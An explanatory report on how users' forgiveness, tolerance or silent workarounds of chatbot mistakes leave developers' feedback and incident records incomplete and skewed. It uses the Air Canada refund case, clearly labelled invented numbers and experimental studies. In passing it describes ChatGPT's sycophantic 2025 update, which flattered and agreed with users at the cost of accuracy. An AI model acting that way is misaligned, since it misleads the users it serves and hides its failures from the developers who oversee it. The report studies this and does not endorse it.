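# How user forgiveness of AI mistakes weakens feedback and incident reporting

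## How an AI failure reaches the record or drops out

Companies that build or run AI chatbots learn about failures partly from their users. In this report, a failure is an output or action that is wrong, harmful or leaves the user's task undone. Developers test their models before release, but some failures appear only in use, and someone has to notice and report them. If users forgive a mistake and say nothing, the developer's record of failures is incomplete. The record may also be skewed, because users may forgive some kinds of mistake more readily than others.

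News of an AI failure travels through four main channels. The most familiar is the rating, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a response. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores the whole of each rated conversation for up to five years and may use it for research or to train models. A complaint is a description of the problem sent to whoever runs the system, often an airline or a shop rather than the lab that built the model. Preference data are records of which of two or more responses a person chose. Developers train models on these records, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company also considers side-by-side choices, ratings and usage patterns when deciding whether to release a new version of ChatGPT.

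The last channel is the incident report, a record of an AI-related harm or near miss that someone sends to a developer, a regulator or a public database. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), people use these reports to try to prevent repeats, look for new kinds of risk, check whether safety measures work, and estimate risks for insurance. Anyone can submit to the public AI Incident Database. Its *About* page lists product developers, researchers and public relations managers among the database's users.

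Ratings and complaints are explicit feedback, which users give on purpose. Developers can also get implicit feedback from what users write or do, such as rephrasing a request that went badly.

### One wrong refund rule, step by step

A failure reaches the record in four steps: the user notices it, holds it against the system and speaks up, and the channel records it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a paper in the sociology of law, called the first three steps naming, blaming and claiming, with examples such as shipyard workers with asbestosis. It argued that most injuries drop out at the early stages, before any court or agency hears of them, and that these losses determine both how many cases arrive and what they are about. A developer who reads only the thumbs-downs misses the failures that dropped out earlier, much as a sociologist who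 reads only court files misses the injuries that never reached court.

A Canadian case shows how an AI failure can reach the record. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt booked the flights. The Civil Resolution Tribunal later decided the resulting small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found that relying on the chatbot was reasonable because a customer has no way to know which part of a website is accurate.

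So there was nothing to notice when the failure happened, and Moffatt might well have given the reply a thumbs-up if asked to rate it. The first step, noticing the failure, came only after Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and learned from airline employees that the rule did not exist. The second step took persistence. Moffatt kept emailing through December and into February, and did not accept a $200 coupon that the airline said it had provided as a goodwill gesture. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The failure was now on the company's record, 89 days after it happened.

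The failure took another year to reach the public. On 14 February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* correctly dates the failure to November 2022, but its six attached reports are all press articles from 2024 and 2025. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also has an entry, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), dated the day after the ruling. If the airline had refunded the money in February 2023, there would have been no ruling for the press to cover, and probably no public entry. The ruling does not establish how many other passengers got the same answer.

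The fourth step can fail even when the user does everything right. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that owners of business accounts can switch off the rating buttons for everyone in their organisation. The *Editorial and Research Guide* for the AI Incident Database, which is public, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. If an AI gives a customer the wrong refund rule, and the customer double-checks it and ignores it, that failure may not qualify for entry.

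### What forgiveness is, and what only looks like it

Forgiveness acts at the second step. *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction* (2025), an article in Frontiers in Computer Science, defines it as a shift in the user's feelings from negative to positive, which keeps the user from abandoning the technology and lets them go on using it "without resentment". For judging a record, a slightly different definition works better, in which the user notices a failure, counts it as one, and lets go of the resentment or the wish to object. The wish to object matters because it leads people to file reports. This definition doesn't require positive feelings, since someone who merely stops minding doesn't file a complaint either.

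The article draws on four online focus groups with 27 people, mostly highly educated young adults, who talked about phones, laptops and ordinary software. It describes how people forgive technology, but it can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users do. Participants weighed the harm from the error against the benefits of the device. They shifted the blame to a programmer or to themselves. They were more forgiving when the company explained the error or gave them a way to respond, and they accepted that technology has faults.

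That last category is too broad to use here. One participant had "no choice but to forgive because it's part of my work", which describes resignation: the user still minds but sees no point in objecting. Another "did not expect Android to work", which is tolerance, because the user expected failures and so never objected to them. Neither fits the article's definition very well, since in neither case does a bad feeling turn into a better one.

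Users also leave failures unreported without forgiving them. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users, 11 of them experienced with complex tasks, about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Some did not notice the failure. One user skimmed the structure of an answer and called this "more of a gut check"; another, when short of time, copied and pasted without thinking about feedback. More often, users noticed the failure and worked around it without reporting it. They repeated the request, started a new chat, tried a rival model, or fixed a mediocre answer by hand. Working around a failure does not imply forgiving it. One participant usually yelled at the chatbot three or four times before opening a new chat, but this would not appear in the ratings.

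A user who reports nothing may also have stopped using the product. In the focus groups, a woman named Michal wanted to send an extremely angry message to a music app, found nowhere to send it, and "just let it go". She then switched to another app, though her words alone could be read as forgiveness. Leaving may be common with chatbots. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

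All these users look the same in ratings data, but a developer would need different ways to hear from them. A resigned user might speak up if the company showed that it acts on complaints. Users who quietly repair a failure leave traces in the conversation, where a developer can look for them. Even a good reporting form won't help with users who never noticed the failure, because they have nothing to report.

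People attached to an AI companion are the hardest test of the definition, because they are the users one would most expect to forgive a chatbot. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, de Ruiter (2026) interviewed 11 users of Replika and ChatGPT, twice each. Eight considered themselves in a romantic relationship with the AI and three in a friendship. They rarely mentioned forgiveness, and de Ruiter concludes that they gave dispensation instead. She uses the philosopher Lucy Allais's distinction between forgiving, which means giving up resentment while still believing that the other did something culpably wrong, and excusing, which means deciding that there was no culpable wrong. Sabrina, one of the interviewees, does not forgive her husband when he forgets things, because he could have paid attention. When ChatGPT forgets, she attributes it to "a programming constraint".

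On Allais's account, then, hardly anyone who understands what a chatbot is could forgive one. The working definition requires the user to count the output as a failure, but not to think the machine guilty of it. The interviewees differ by that standard. Sabrina knows beforehand what ChatGPT can and cannot remember, so her response to its lapses is closer to tolerance. Georgia, a care worker, gets angry when her companion tells her things that are untrue, then reminds herself what kind of entity it is and blames herself for having forgotten. Even if a philosopher would call this an excuse, she noticed the failure, minded it and let it go, which is the sense of forgiveness that matters for whether a failure gets recorded.

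Chloe fits neither description. When her companion said something hurtful, she objected to it directly and at once. But she says she could never press the button that requests a different response, because she doesn't see her companion as a robot. Her objection stayed inside the conversation, where a developer could find it only by reading implicit feedback. Sabrina, meanwhile, says that OpenAI made the model forget. A user can excuse the chatbot but still blame the company, and such a user might still complain. Interviews with eleven devoted users cannot show how common any of this is, but they give reason not to assume that every warm feeling towards a chatbot means a lost report.

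### Ten thousand conversations

The following example uses invented rates, not measured shares of unreported failures, to illustrate the effect on a record.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month and 1,800 of them contain one failure each. Users notice half of the failures, which is 900. They forgive 40% of those, or 360, and so hold 540 against the system. Of these they report 5%, and the developer receives 27 reports. As a formula:

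reports = failures × share noticed × (1 − share forgiven) × share of the rest reported

27 = 1,800 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05

The reporting rate, the share of actual failures that reach the record, is 27 out of 1,800, or 1.5%. The final 5% covers both reporting a failure and having the report recorded. The example also assumes that users who forgive an error never report it. This is a strong assumption, because people can stop minding an error and still think someone should fix it.

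Of the 1,773 failures missing from the record, users never noticed 900 and forgave 360. The other 513 went unreported because users tolerated the failure, resigned themselves to it, quietly fixed it themselves, left or had no button for reporting it. Forgiveness is the smallest of these three losses. If users forgave nothing, the developer would still receive only 45 reports.

Forgiveness does more damage when its rate changes. If it rises from 40% to 60% and everything else stays the same, users hold 360 failures against the system and report 18. Reports fall by a third even though the chatbot has not improved. A real repair that cut failures from 1,800 to 1,200, with forgiveness still at 40%, would also produce 18 reports. Worse, if failures rose from 1,800 to 2,700 while forgiveness rose to 60%, the developer would receive 27 reports, the same as before, and might conclude that nothing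 had changed.

The example so far assumes that every kind of failure is equally likely to go unreported. The 1,800 failures might consist of 1,000 blunt ones, such as code that crashes, and 800 flattering ones, in which the chatbot agrees with a mistaken user or praises poor work. If users report both kinds at 1.5%, the developer gets 15 reports of blunt failures and 12 of flattering ones. These are few reports, but they are in the right proportion, so a team that ranks its problems by number of reports would rank them correctly, although chance could change the order with numbers this small.

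Suppose instead that users report 2.5% of the 1,000 blunt failures and 0.25% of the 800 flattering ones. The total is still 27 reports, but 25 are of blunt failures and 2 are of flattering ones, so blunt failures appear more than twelve times as common when the true ratio is five to four. This is selective non-reporting, in which failures go unreported at rates that depend on the kind of failure or the kind of user. The reports still rank the two problems correctly here, but only because blunt failures are in fact more common. If there were 800 blunt failures and 1,000 flattering ones, blunt failures would still rank first, by 20 reports to 2 or 3. Flattering failures would have to be ten times as common as blunt ones to produce as many reports. In the original case, a team that fixed all 1,000 blunt failures would see its reports drop from 27 to 2, with 800 failures left.

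The rates are made up, but there is some reason to expect a gap in that direction. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users more at the cost of accuracy. Users who tried the update in a small test before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI later acknowledged that user feedback can "favor more agreeable responses". Users may even give a thumbs-up to a response that is wrong but flatters them.

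Users sometimes recognize flattery, though. Four of the five inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed were uneasy that ChatGPT told them what they wanted to hear. The same four said either that they had not known they could give feedback or that ChatGPT had never prompted them for it, so the developer was unlikely to hear about the problem from them.

This leaves open where in the chain the flattering failures disappear. Two quite different stories fit the invented figures equally well:

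| | Failures | Noticed | Forgiven | Held against the system | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users miss flattery** | | | | | |
| Blunt | 1,000 | 820 | 320 | 500 | 25 |
| Flattering | 800 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| **Users forgive flattery** | | | | | |
| Blunt | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 25 |
| Flattering | 800 | 400 | 360 | 40 | 2 |

In both stories users notice 900 failures, forgive 360 and report 27, as in the original example. In the first, hardly anyone sees the flattery, so a reminder to send feedback would achieve little. In the second, 360 people saw it and let it pass, and some of them might say so if asked. The developer has the same 27 reports either way. An audit sample, in which randomly drawn cases are checked for failures whether or not anyone complained, could reveal that there were about 800 flattering failures, but not whether users missed or forgave them. Someone would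 have to ask the users, but Felstiner and colleagues noted in the case of sick shipyard workers that a question about symptoms is likely to change what the person perceives.

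## Finding out whether users forgive AI mistakes

The users of the invented chatbot forgave 40% of the failures they noticed. Experiments have not produced a real figure to replace this one, because researchers have mostly asked whether people go easier on an AI than on a person who makes the same mistake. In some experiments people judged the AI more mildly, but in others they dropped an AI adviser after one error and stayed with a human one. These results conflict partly because "forgiving" can mean blaming the machine less, thinking better of the company behind it, or continuing to take the AI's advice.

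### Milder judgements of an algorithm

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people judge a company after a harmful or offensive mistake. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment firm and rated their attitude toward it. The scale ran from 0 to 7, according to *Sorry, Siri*, the McCombs School of Business' summary of the research. When the firm had made no mistake, average ratings did not differ significantly between a firm that relied on algorithms (5.55) and one that relied on employees (5.31). Other participants read that an error had lost customers' money. They gave the firm an average of 4.55 if an algorithm was at fault and 3.63 if a manager was. The gap after an error is about 0.55 in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small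 and 0.5 medium.

Most of the later gaps were smaller. In one study, 251 people read about a real recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles. Those told that an algorithm had caused the fault rated the brand 4.59 on average, compared with 4.17 among those told that employees had caused it (d of about 0.25).

Some experiments measured what people did. In one, a retailer's charity appeal had called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". Participants could give part of their 150-cent fee to the charity through the retailer. On average, they gave 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the appeal and 8 cents if managers had. In another, people offered more careers advice to a website after an algorithm's error than after an employee's (3.19 items against 2.49). This result deserves little weight because the paper gives an overall average of 2.52, which is impossible unless nearly everyone was in the employee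 group. A third experiment is closest to ordinary use because the failure happened to the participants themselves. It interrupted their online task, and they were more willing to repeat it if an algorithm was to blame.

Srinivasan and Abi argue that people are more lenient because an algorithm seems less able to intend and to act, so they hold it less responsible and the company's reputation suffers less. In the Fiat Chrysler experiment, participants rated the algorithm lower than the employees on agency (3.65 against 4.87) and responsibility (4.53 against 5.11). But this effect of agency through responsibility accounts for only about 0.13 of the 0.42-point gap in attitude toward the brand. Agency also had a separate, opposite association with attitude. Among people who assigned equal responsibility, each extra point of agency went with a brand attitude 0.31 points higher. Multiplied by the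 1.22-point difference in agency, this favours the human culprit by 0.38 points, which more than cancels the 0.13. Something else must produce most of the leniency, and Srinivasan and Abi accept that there may be other mechanisms.

The leniency was also easy to remove. In four experiments with between 310 and 400 participants each, changing one detail of the algorithm or its task was enough:

| Mistake | Detail | Attitude if an algorithm erred | Attitude if a person erred |
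|---|---|---|---|
| Lost investments | Nameless algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Lost investments | Algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive tweets on display | Plain algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive tweets on display | Machine learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Qualified students rejected | Error in using test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| Qualified students rejected | Error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
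| Unsuitable clothes | Stylist works alone | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Unsuitable clothes | Stylist consults the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

A modern chatbot learns from data, talks with the user, often has a name and does plenty of subjective work. If these results carry over, the company behind it should expect no leniency, and perhaps harsher treatment than a company whose employee made the same mistake. They may not, since the experiments predate ChatGPT and tested each of these traits separately. It is also unclear why the traits matter. Srinivasan and Abi argue that each makes the algorithm seem more human, but people who read about an algorithm named Charles rated the source of the error hardly more human than those who read about a nameless one (4.26 against 4.15).

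In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found leniency even towards a machine that learns, which they call the algorithmic outrage deficit. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screener, either a human resources specialist or a "self-learning AI system", gave women lower ratings. In the main test, 770 people rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the screener's actions, averaging 61 out of 100 for the AI and 73 for the person (d = 0.42). A first batch of 240 people had shown no significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and did so.

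Five replications, which also covered race and age discrimination, found effect sizes (d) between 0.26 and 0.80. The largest effect came from a sample of 122 people and the smallest from a roughly representative British sample of 1,503. Small samples give less precise estimates, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

Bigman and colleagues think people are less angry at an algorithm because they don't suspect it of prejudice. They tested this by varying what they told participants about the programmers. An algorithm from a firm known for paying women less provoked about as much outrage as the human specialist (5.83 and 5.85 out of 7), while one from a firm run by women and known for equal pay provoked much less (4.96). The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have been angry with the sexist firm. Still, their evidence for a cause is better than Srinivasan and Abi's,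 because they manipulated the suspected motive and outrage changed with it.

But the explanation may not apply to much besides discrimination. Few people would suspect malice if an airline employee misquoted a refund rule, so a chatbot's apparent lack of malice would do little to make them forgive it more readily for the same mistake.

People may become more lenient as they learn how AI systems work. In a study of 155 employees at Norwegian technology companies, participants were also less outraged by the algorithm (d = 0.34), and the gap was larger among those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI.

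### Quicker to abandon an AI adviser

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make a mistake abandon it faster than they abandon a person who makes the same mistake. They called this algorithm aversion. Srinivasan and Abi note in their review of the research that people still prefer human advice even when it leads to worse results.

Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans* describes a University of Wisconsin study in which 160 undergraduates forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms. They received advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist in managing operating rooms, and at first they trusted both equally. After seven of the 14 rounds, the adviser gave them faulty advice. Use of the computer's advice then fell from 70% to below 45%, while use of the specialist's fell by about 5%.

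OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper with the same title, describes two experiments that added an apology. Participants estimated people's weight, which has a right answer, or scored their attractiveness, which doesn't. An AI or a human expert gave accurate advice at first and then made an obvious error. The researchers tracked the weight that participants gave to the advice:

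weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 kg from the adviser and settles on 75 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.75. After an error and an apology, this weight fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. In the example, these falls would lower the final estimate to 66 kg with the AI and about 68 kg with the human. So people penalised both advisers heavily, and the AI somewhat more. OwnYourAI calls these users "less forgiving" of AI, but their reported confidence in the advice showed no such difference.

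More recent evidence from real conversations shows no consistent difference in how students react to mistakes from a tutor labelled human and one labelled AI. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 computer science students took two tutoring sessions by text chat, one supposedly with a human and one with an AI, but the same human tutor ran both. The tutor sometimes marked a right answer wrong, misunderstood a question or set a problem that was too easy, and students reported five such mistakes under each label. They thought less of a tutor who made mistakes, but they usually explained the mistakes away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected them.

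The study had five mistakes on each side, so it could have missed even a large difference. Its interviews are more useful because they show how people can have the same mild reaction for different reasons. One student called the supposed AI's mistake "expected", because AI "doesn't remember a lot". Another excused the human tutor with "It's okay. We humans make mistakes." The first response is closer to tolerance and the second to forgiveness, but a developer who saw only the ratings could not tell them apart.

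### The results sorted by outcome

Much of the conflict goes away when the results are sorted by what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | AI compared with a person | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the mistake, or outrage at it | Lower | d of 0.26 to 0.80 for outrage in Bigman and colleagues; lower responsibility ratings in Srinivasan and Abi |
| Judgement of the company | Often milder, sometimes equal or harsher | d of about 0.25 to 0.55 in Srinivasan and Abi, but no leniency for a named or learning algorithm |
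| Use of its advice afterwards | Falls further | 70% to below 45%, against a fall of about 5%, in Quartz; 0.45 against 0.34 in OwnYourAI |
| Reaction to a mistake in conversation | No consistent difference | Ten mistakes in the interviews of Vu and colleagues |

People can blame a machine less than they would a person and still stop relying on it. Blame depends partly on intent, while continued reliance depends on whether people expect the next answer to be right. Someone may feel no anger at a navigation app that sends them into a dead end, but still switch to another app the next day.

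Blame and use should also be treated separately because the type of task may affect them differently. In Srinivasan and Abi's admissions experiment, participants judged the university more leniently for an algorithm's error when the task was objective. In the experiments that OwnYourAI summarises, reliance on the AI fell more after errors in objective tasks. This makes sense if people excuse a machine morally but still expect it to calculate correctly. The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

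People's reactions to an AI's mistakes may also depend on whether they chose to use it. Srinivasan and Abi point out that in their scenarios the company, not the consumer, chose to use the algorithm, while research on algorithm aversion looks at people deciding whether to use one themselves. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that makes a similar distinction between bystanders who evaluate advice and people who must decide whether to follow it. The meta-analysis covers preferences for human or AI advice and doesn't test reactions to errors, but it gives another reason to be careful about applying bystanders' judgements to users.

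The evidence on companies is mixed even when sorted by outcome. Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the hiring company before and after 458 participants learned of the discrimination. People already disliked the idea of an algorithm screening applications, so outrage started higher for the company with the algorithm (24 out of 100) than for the one without (11). Outrage at the company with the algorithm then rose by less, and the two companies ended at 65 and 60, with no significant difference. Similarly, customers of an airline that replaces its staff with a chatbot may not blame the chatbot much for a mistake, but some may already be annoyed with the airline for using one.

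In another of their experiments, 211 people compared two companies side by side and judged the one with the discriminating algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60). They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm favoured women than when a human specialist did (42 against 51). If this applies to chatbots, users might be slower both to praise good answers and to condemn bad ones, so a developer could not correct for it simply by counting every thumbs-down twice.

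Bigman and colleagues also told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. The men rated the company's legal liability at 49 out of 100 if an algorithm had screened the applications and 67 if a person had (d = 0.61). This difference may not extend to unintended harm, since the questions were specifically about whether the company had acted with prejudice. People might well find a company liable for harm caused by a chatbot's mistake without thinking that anybody intended it.

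None of these comparisons between AI and humans measures whether the user noticed the failure, minded it and then let it go, which is what matters most for a feedback record. Low outrage could mean that participants forgave the algorithm, or that they were never very angry with it. Likewise, a person may keep using a bad adviser without forgiving it, because there is no other.

### What makes users more forgiving

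The evidence on whether people forgive human-like AI more readily looks contradictory. In *When chatbots make errors* (2024), an online experiment with 580 people, participants were more forgiving of chatbots that were more human-like. Srinivasan and Abi found that giving an algorithm the name Charles lowered people's opinion of the company. Bigman and colleagues expected a more human-like algorithm to cause more outrage, but average outrage was almost the same for an algorithm described as "just like a human being" (51.8 out of 100) and one described as a tool (52.1).

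This last result suggests how the other two could both be right. In Bigman and colleagues' analysis, the human-like description raised outrage by about 9 points by making people more inclined to suspect prejudice, but some other effect of the description lowered it by about the same amount. They suggest that human-likeness also encourages trust and forgiveness, as earlier research had found. Which effect is stronger might depend on the mistake. Human-like tastes make an algorithm seem more sinister if it rejects women, but a friendly manner may make people more forgiving of a chatbot that has only misunderstood a question.

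People in the 580-person experiment forgave the human-like chatbot's errors because they saw them as less severe, felt less aversion to them, and put more of the blame on themselves. This should worry a developer who relies on complaints, since a user who thinks "I must have asked it badly" may never count the output as a failure. The friendly design would then keep users from recognizing failures, rather than lead them to forgive failures they had recognized, though a questionnaire might record both as a forgiving attitude.

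These studies offer little evidence on whether people who feel close to an AI forgive it more, though it seems natural that they would. The companion users whom de Ruiter interviewed made allowances for their AIs, but they had chosen to stay with them, so the sample would have missed people who left because their companions angered them too often. Vu and colleagues' students gave the supposed human tutor a higher median score for connection (19 out of 24, against 16), although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Eleven of them questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. Even so, the students reacted to mistakes in much the same way whether the tutor was labelled human or AI. The 580-person experiment, which included chatbots built for relationships as well as for tasks, found that forgiveness depended on the context of use. However, giving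 a chatbot a relationship role is not the same as measuring attachment that has developed over months.

Apologies are easier to change than attachment, and researchers have tested many. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this work and found mixed effects, partly because apologies differ in content. *Who's Sorry Now* (Fowler, Gill and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people to compare rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots after different types of error, and people generally preferred the explanatory ones. This shows which apology people like best when they see several, but they could prefer an explanation without forgiving the mistake.

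OwnYourAI summarises experiments in which a simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. An apology that gave a cause did better in the objective task, and best when it blamed something outside the AI, such as the information people had given it. In other studies, accepting the blame worked better. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people played an investment game with advice from an AI agent, and human-like agents regained trust better by taking responsibility. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* reports that 37 people found agents more intelligent and likeable when they apologised sincerely and took the blame than when they shifted it to others. Human-likeness could explain the difference, because people may expect a human-like agent to admit fault and a plain tool to report what went wrong, but the samples are too small to be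 confident of that.

Science Says, a marketing newsletter, describes four experiments with 1,919 people in which self-deprecating humour made people up to 47.8% more forgiving of a wrong recommendation. Humour helped less with bigger problems, such as giving wrong information to a customer who was already angry.

How a company responds to a mistake also affects its reputation. Srinivasan and Abi told 368 people that Fiat Chrysler would respond to its cruise control fault with closer supervision, either by managers or by technology. If an algorithm had caused the fault, people thought better of the brand when it promised technological supervision (4.71) rather than human supervision (4.13). So announcing that staff will now check a chatbot's answers might not win customers back.

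None of these measures makes the original answer better. A developer should therefore log changes to tone, persona and apology wording as well as changes to the model, and be suspicious if ratings improve after only the tone, persona or wording has changed.

Severity probably matters as well, but the evidence is indirect. In the 580-person experiment, forgiveness was associated with perceived severity, and users can misjudge how severe an error is. For example, a made-up legal citation may seem trivial to a user until a judge reads it. The user might forgive the error at first and be furious a month later, and a rating taken straight after the answer would miss that change.

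### Measuring forgiveness on a product's own users

Most of the studies that found leniency were vignette studies, in which people read a short story about a mistake and rate their reactions. These studies are good for isolating a cause, since the researcher can change one detail and keep the rest, but they are much less useful for predicting how many of a chatbot's users will forgive its mistakes.

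Participants in a vignette study are told at once that an error occurred and who made it. In real life, many failures may go unrecorded because nobody notices them. Jake Moffatt, for example, did not know that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong until after the flights. Participants also lose nothing from the error they read about. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied people whom the discrimination did not affect. In their British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, but among women the difference fell just short of significance. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it would need repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that victims are as lenient as onlookers.

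Stated attitudes can also differ from behaviour. TU Dortmund, a German university, describes an online experiment with 261 people in which conversational AI agents tried to recover from a simulated failure. A human-like response and an explanation of the AI's workings restored stated trust about equally well, but the explanation led to significantly more continued use. A team that measured only trust would have missed this difference.

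To find out what its own users do, a team should start with real failures from an audit sample and contact the users who received them, including those who never complained. It should ask separate questions, because a single rating of satisfaction mixes together states that call for different repairs:

| What to measure | How to measure it | What it helps distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Ask some users before a task how often they expect errors | Tolerance from forgiveness |
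| Noticing | Ask whether the answer was right and useful, before mentioning any error | An unnoticed failure from a forgiven one |
| Blame | Show the correction, then ask whether the chatbot, the company or the user was at fault | Forgiveness of the chatbot from anger at the company or self-blame |
| Resentment | Ask how much the failure bothered them at the time and how much it does now | Forgiveness from never having minded |
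| Wish to object | Ask whether they want the company to know, and whether they think it would act | Forgiveness from resignation |
| Continued use | Check whether they return, and whether they use it again for the same kind of task | Forgiveness from quietly leaving |

The order is important because once the team has shown someone the correct answer, it can't find out whether they would have noticed the error themselves. Users who learn of the error only from the team belong in a separate group, since they did not know about the failure when it happened and so could not have forgiven it then. Their reaction shows how they might respond if the product made its mistakes easier to notice. It would also help to contact some users within a day and others after a few weeks, because consequences may take time to appear and annoyance may fade.

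To learn what causes forgiveness, the team can randomly assign users different apologies after a failure that the system has already detected and corrected. It should compare how often users return and whether they want to object, as well as their ratings. Withholding a correction to see who complains would be hard to justify, especially for medical or financial answers.

Such a survey needs more failures than one might think. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in forgiveness from 40% to 60%, the change that cut reports by a third in the invented example. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation gives the number of users needed in each period:

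n ≈ 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

All 94 respondents must have noticed a failure. If users notice half of the failures and one in five answers the survey, the team has to find 940 failures in each period. If 18% of conversations contain failures, as in the invented example, the team has to check about 5,200 conversations before the change and another 5,200 after it. A smaller survey could still show that most users never noticed the failures, which would be useful to know before anyone spends money on better apologies.

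The people who answer will not be typical. Angry users may be especially eager to reply, which would make forgiveness look rarer than it is, while users who have left for another product may not reply at all. The team can offer to pay a random sample of those who didn't reply for a short answer, then compare their answers with those from people who replied the first time.

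## Finding out whether forgiveness keeps people from complaining

Such a survey would show how many users forgive a failure, but not how many of them would otherwise have complained. In the invented chatbot example, users who forgave never reported, so monthly reports fell from 27 to 18 when forgiveness rose from 40% to 60%. If forgiving users instead report half as often as the rest, the same rise cuts reports only from 36 to about 32. If they report just as often, the developer gets 45 reports at either level of forgiveness.

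Hardly anyone has directly tested whether forgiveness keeps people from complaining. Researchers who study how people respond to AI failures usually ask about negative word of mouth, meaning criticism of the company to friends and other customers. People can criticize a company this way without telling the company itself, so word of mouth is an imperfect substitute for the ratings and complaints that developers receive.

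### Dissatisfied but quiet

Huang (2021), in *Three Essays on Consumer Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, describes three studies, run with Matthew Philp, of negative word of mouth. The first comprised three experiments, each with 115 to 123 participants. Participants imagined a disastrous holiday, a disappointing investment portfolio or a meal plan they disliked, which either an employee or an AI system had put together. They then rated statements such as "I will spread negative word of mouth about the company" from 1 to 7. The second study repeated the holiday scenario.

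| Failure | Bad word of mouth if an AI failed | Bad word of mouth if an employee failed |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 5.41 | 6.18 |
| Investments | 4.21 | 4.93 |
| Meal plan | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| Holiday, second study | 4.37 | 5.20 |

In the second study, Huang and Philp also asked the 100 people whose holiday had gone wrong how they felt about it. Dissatisfaction averaged 6.14 with the AI and 6.39 with the employee, and agreement that the company was solely responsible averaged 5.02 and 5.31. Neither difference was significant. People were less willing to criticise the company after the AI's failure, although they were about as unhappy and blamed the company about as much. They seem to have kept quiet without forgiving the company, so it would be wrong to take their silence as goodwill.

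The evidence isn't conclusive, because a sample of 100 can't rule out a difference in dissatisfaction of up to 0.7 points. The study also didn't measure resentment, and people can forgive a travel agency and still be dissatisfied with a ruined holiday.

Huang and Philp's explanation is that criticising the AI felt to customers like criticising themselves, because it had based its choices on their own travel history and web behaviour. In the third study, 205 people read only about AI systems. After a failure, their willingness to spread bad word of mouth averaged 4.32 if the AI had used their own data and 5.21 if it had used other customers' data. The second figure is almost the same as that for the human employee in the second study, so the use of personal data might explain the whole gap between AI and employee.

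It is less certain that a feeling of connection was the reason. Even participants whose own data the AI had used felt little connection to it after the failure (2.45 out of 7, against 1.74 for the others). The statistical analysis also tested a slightly different idea, that failure weakens the connection and so increases bad word of mouth. If people keep quiet to avoid looking foolish to their friends, they might still press a thumbs-down button, since nobody they know will see it.

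The kind of mistake also matters. In Belanche, Casaló and Flavián (2026), *When AI Fails*, 232 Americans read about a travel agency's plan that either worked or fell through. Failure increased bad word of mouth more when a human agent had made the plan than when a generative AI had. A second experiment, with 225 people, compared ordinary mistakes with hallucinations, which are plausible but fabricated or illogical answers. The ordinary mistakes were a museum closed at that time of year and a restaurant that required booking. The hallucinations were a museum that did not exist and a restaurant without the outdoor tables the customer had asked for.

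Participants rated the two outcomes as about equally bad, but hallucinations led to more bad word of mouth and less loyalty. Hallucinations had a clearly stronger effect on loyalty and willingness to recommend the agency when they came from an AI. For bad word of mouth, the added effect of AI was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), so it is weak evidence that people single out AI hallucinations for public criticism.

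If users file reports in the same pattern, the record will over-represent invented museums and under-represent closed ones, which would be selective non-reporting. But the researchers told participants that the museum did not exist. A customer who reads the plan and then cancels the trip may never find out.

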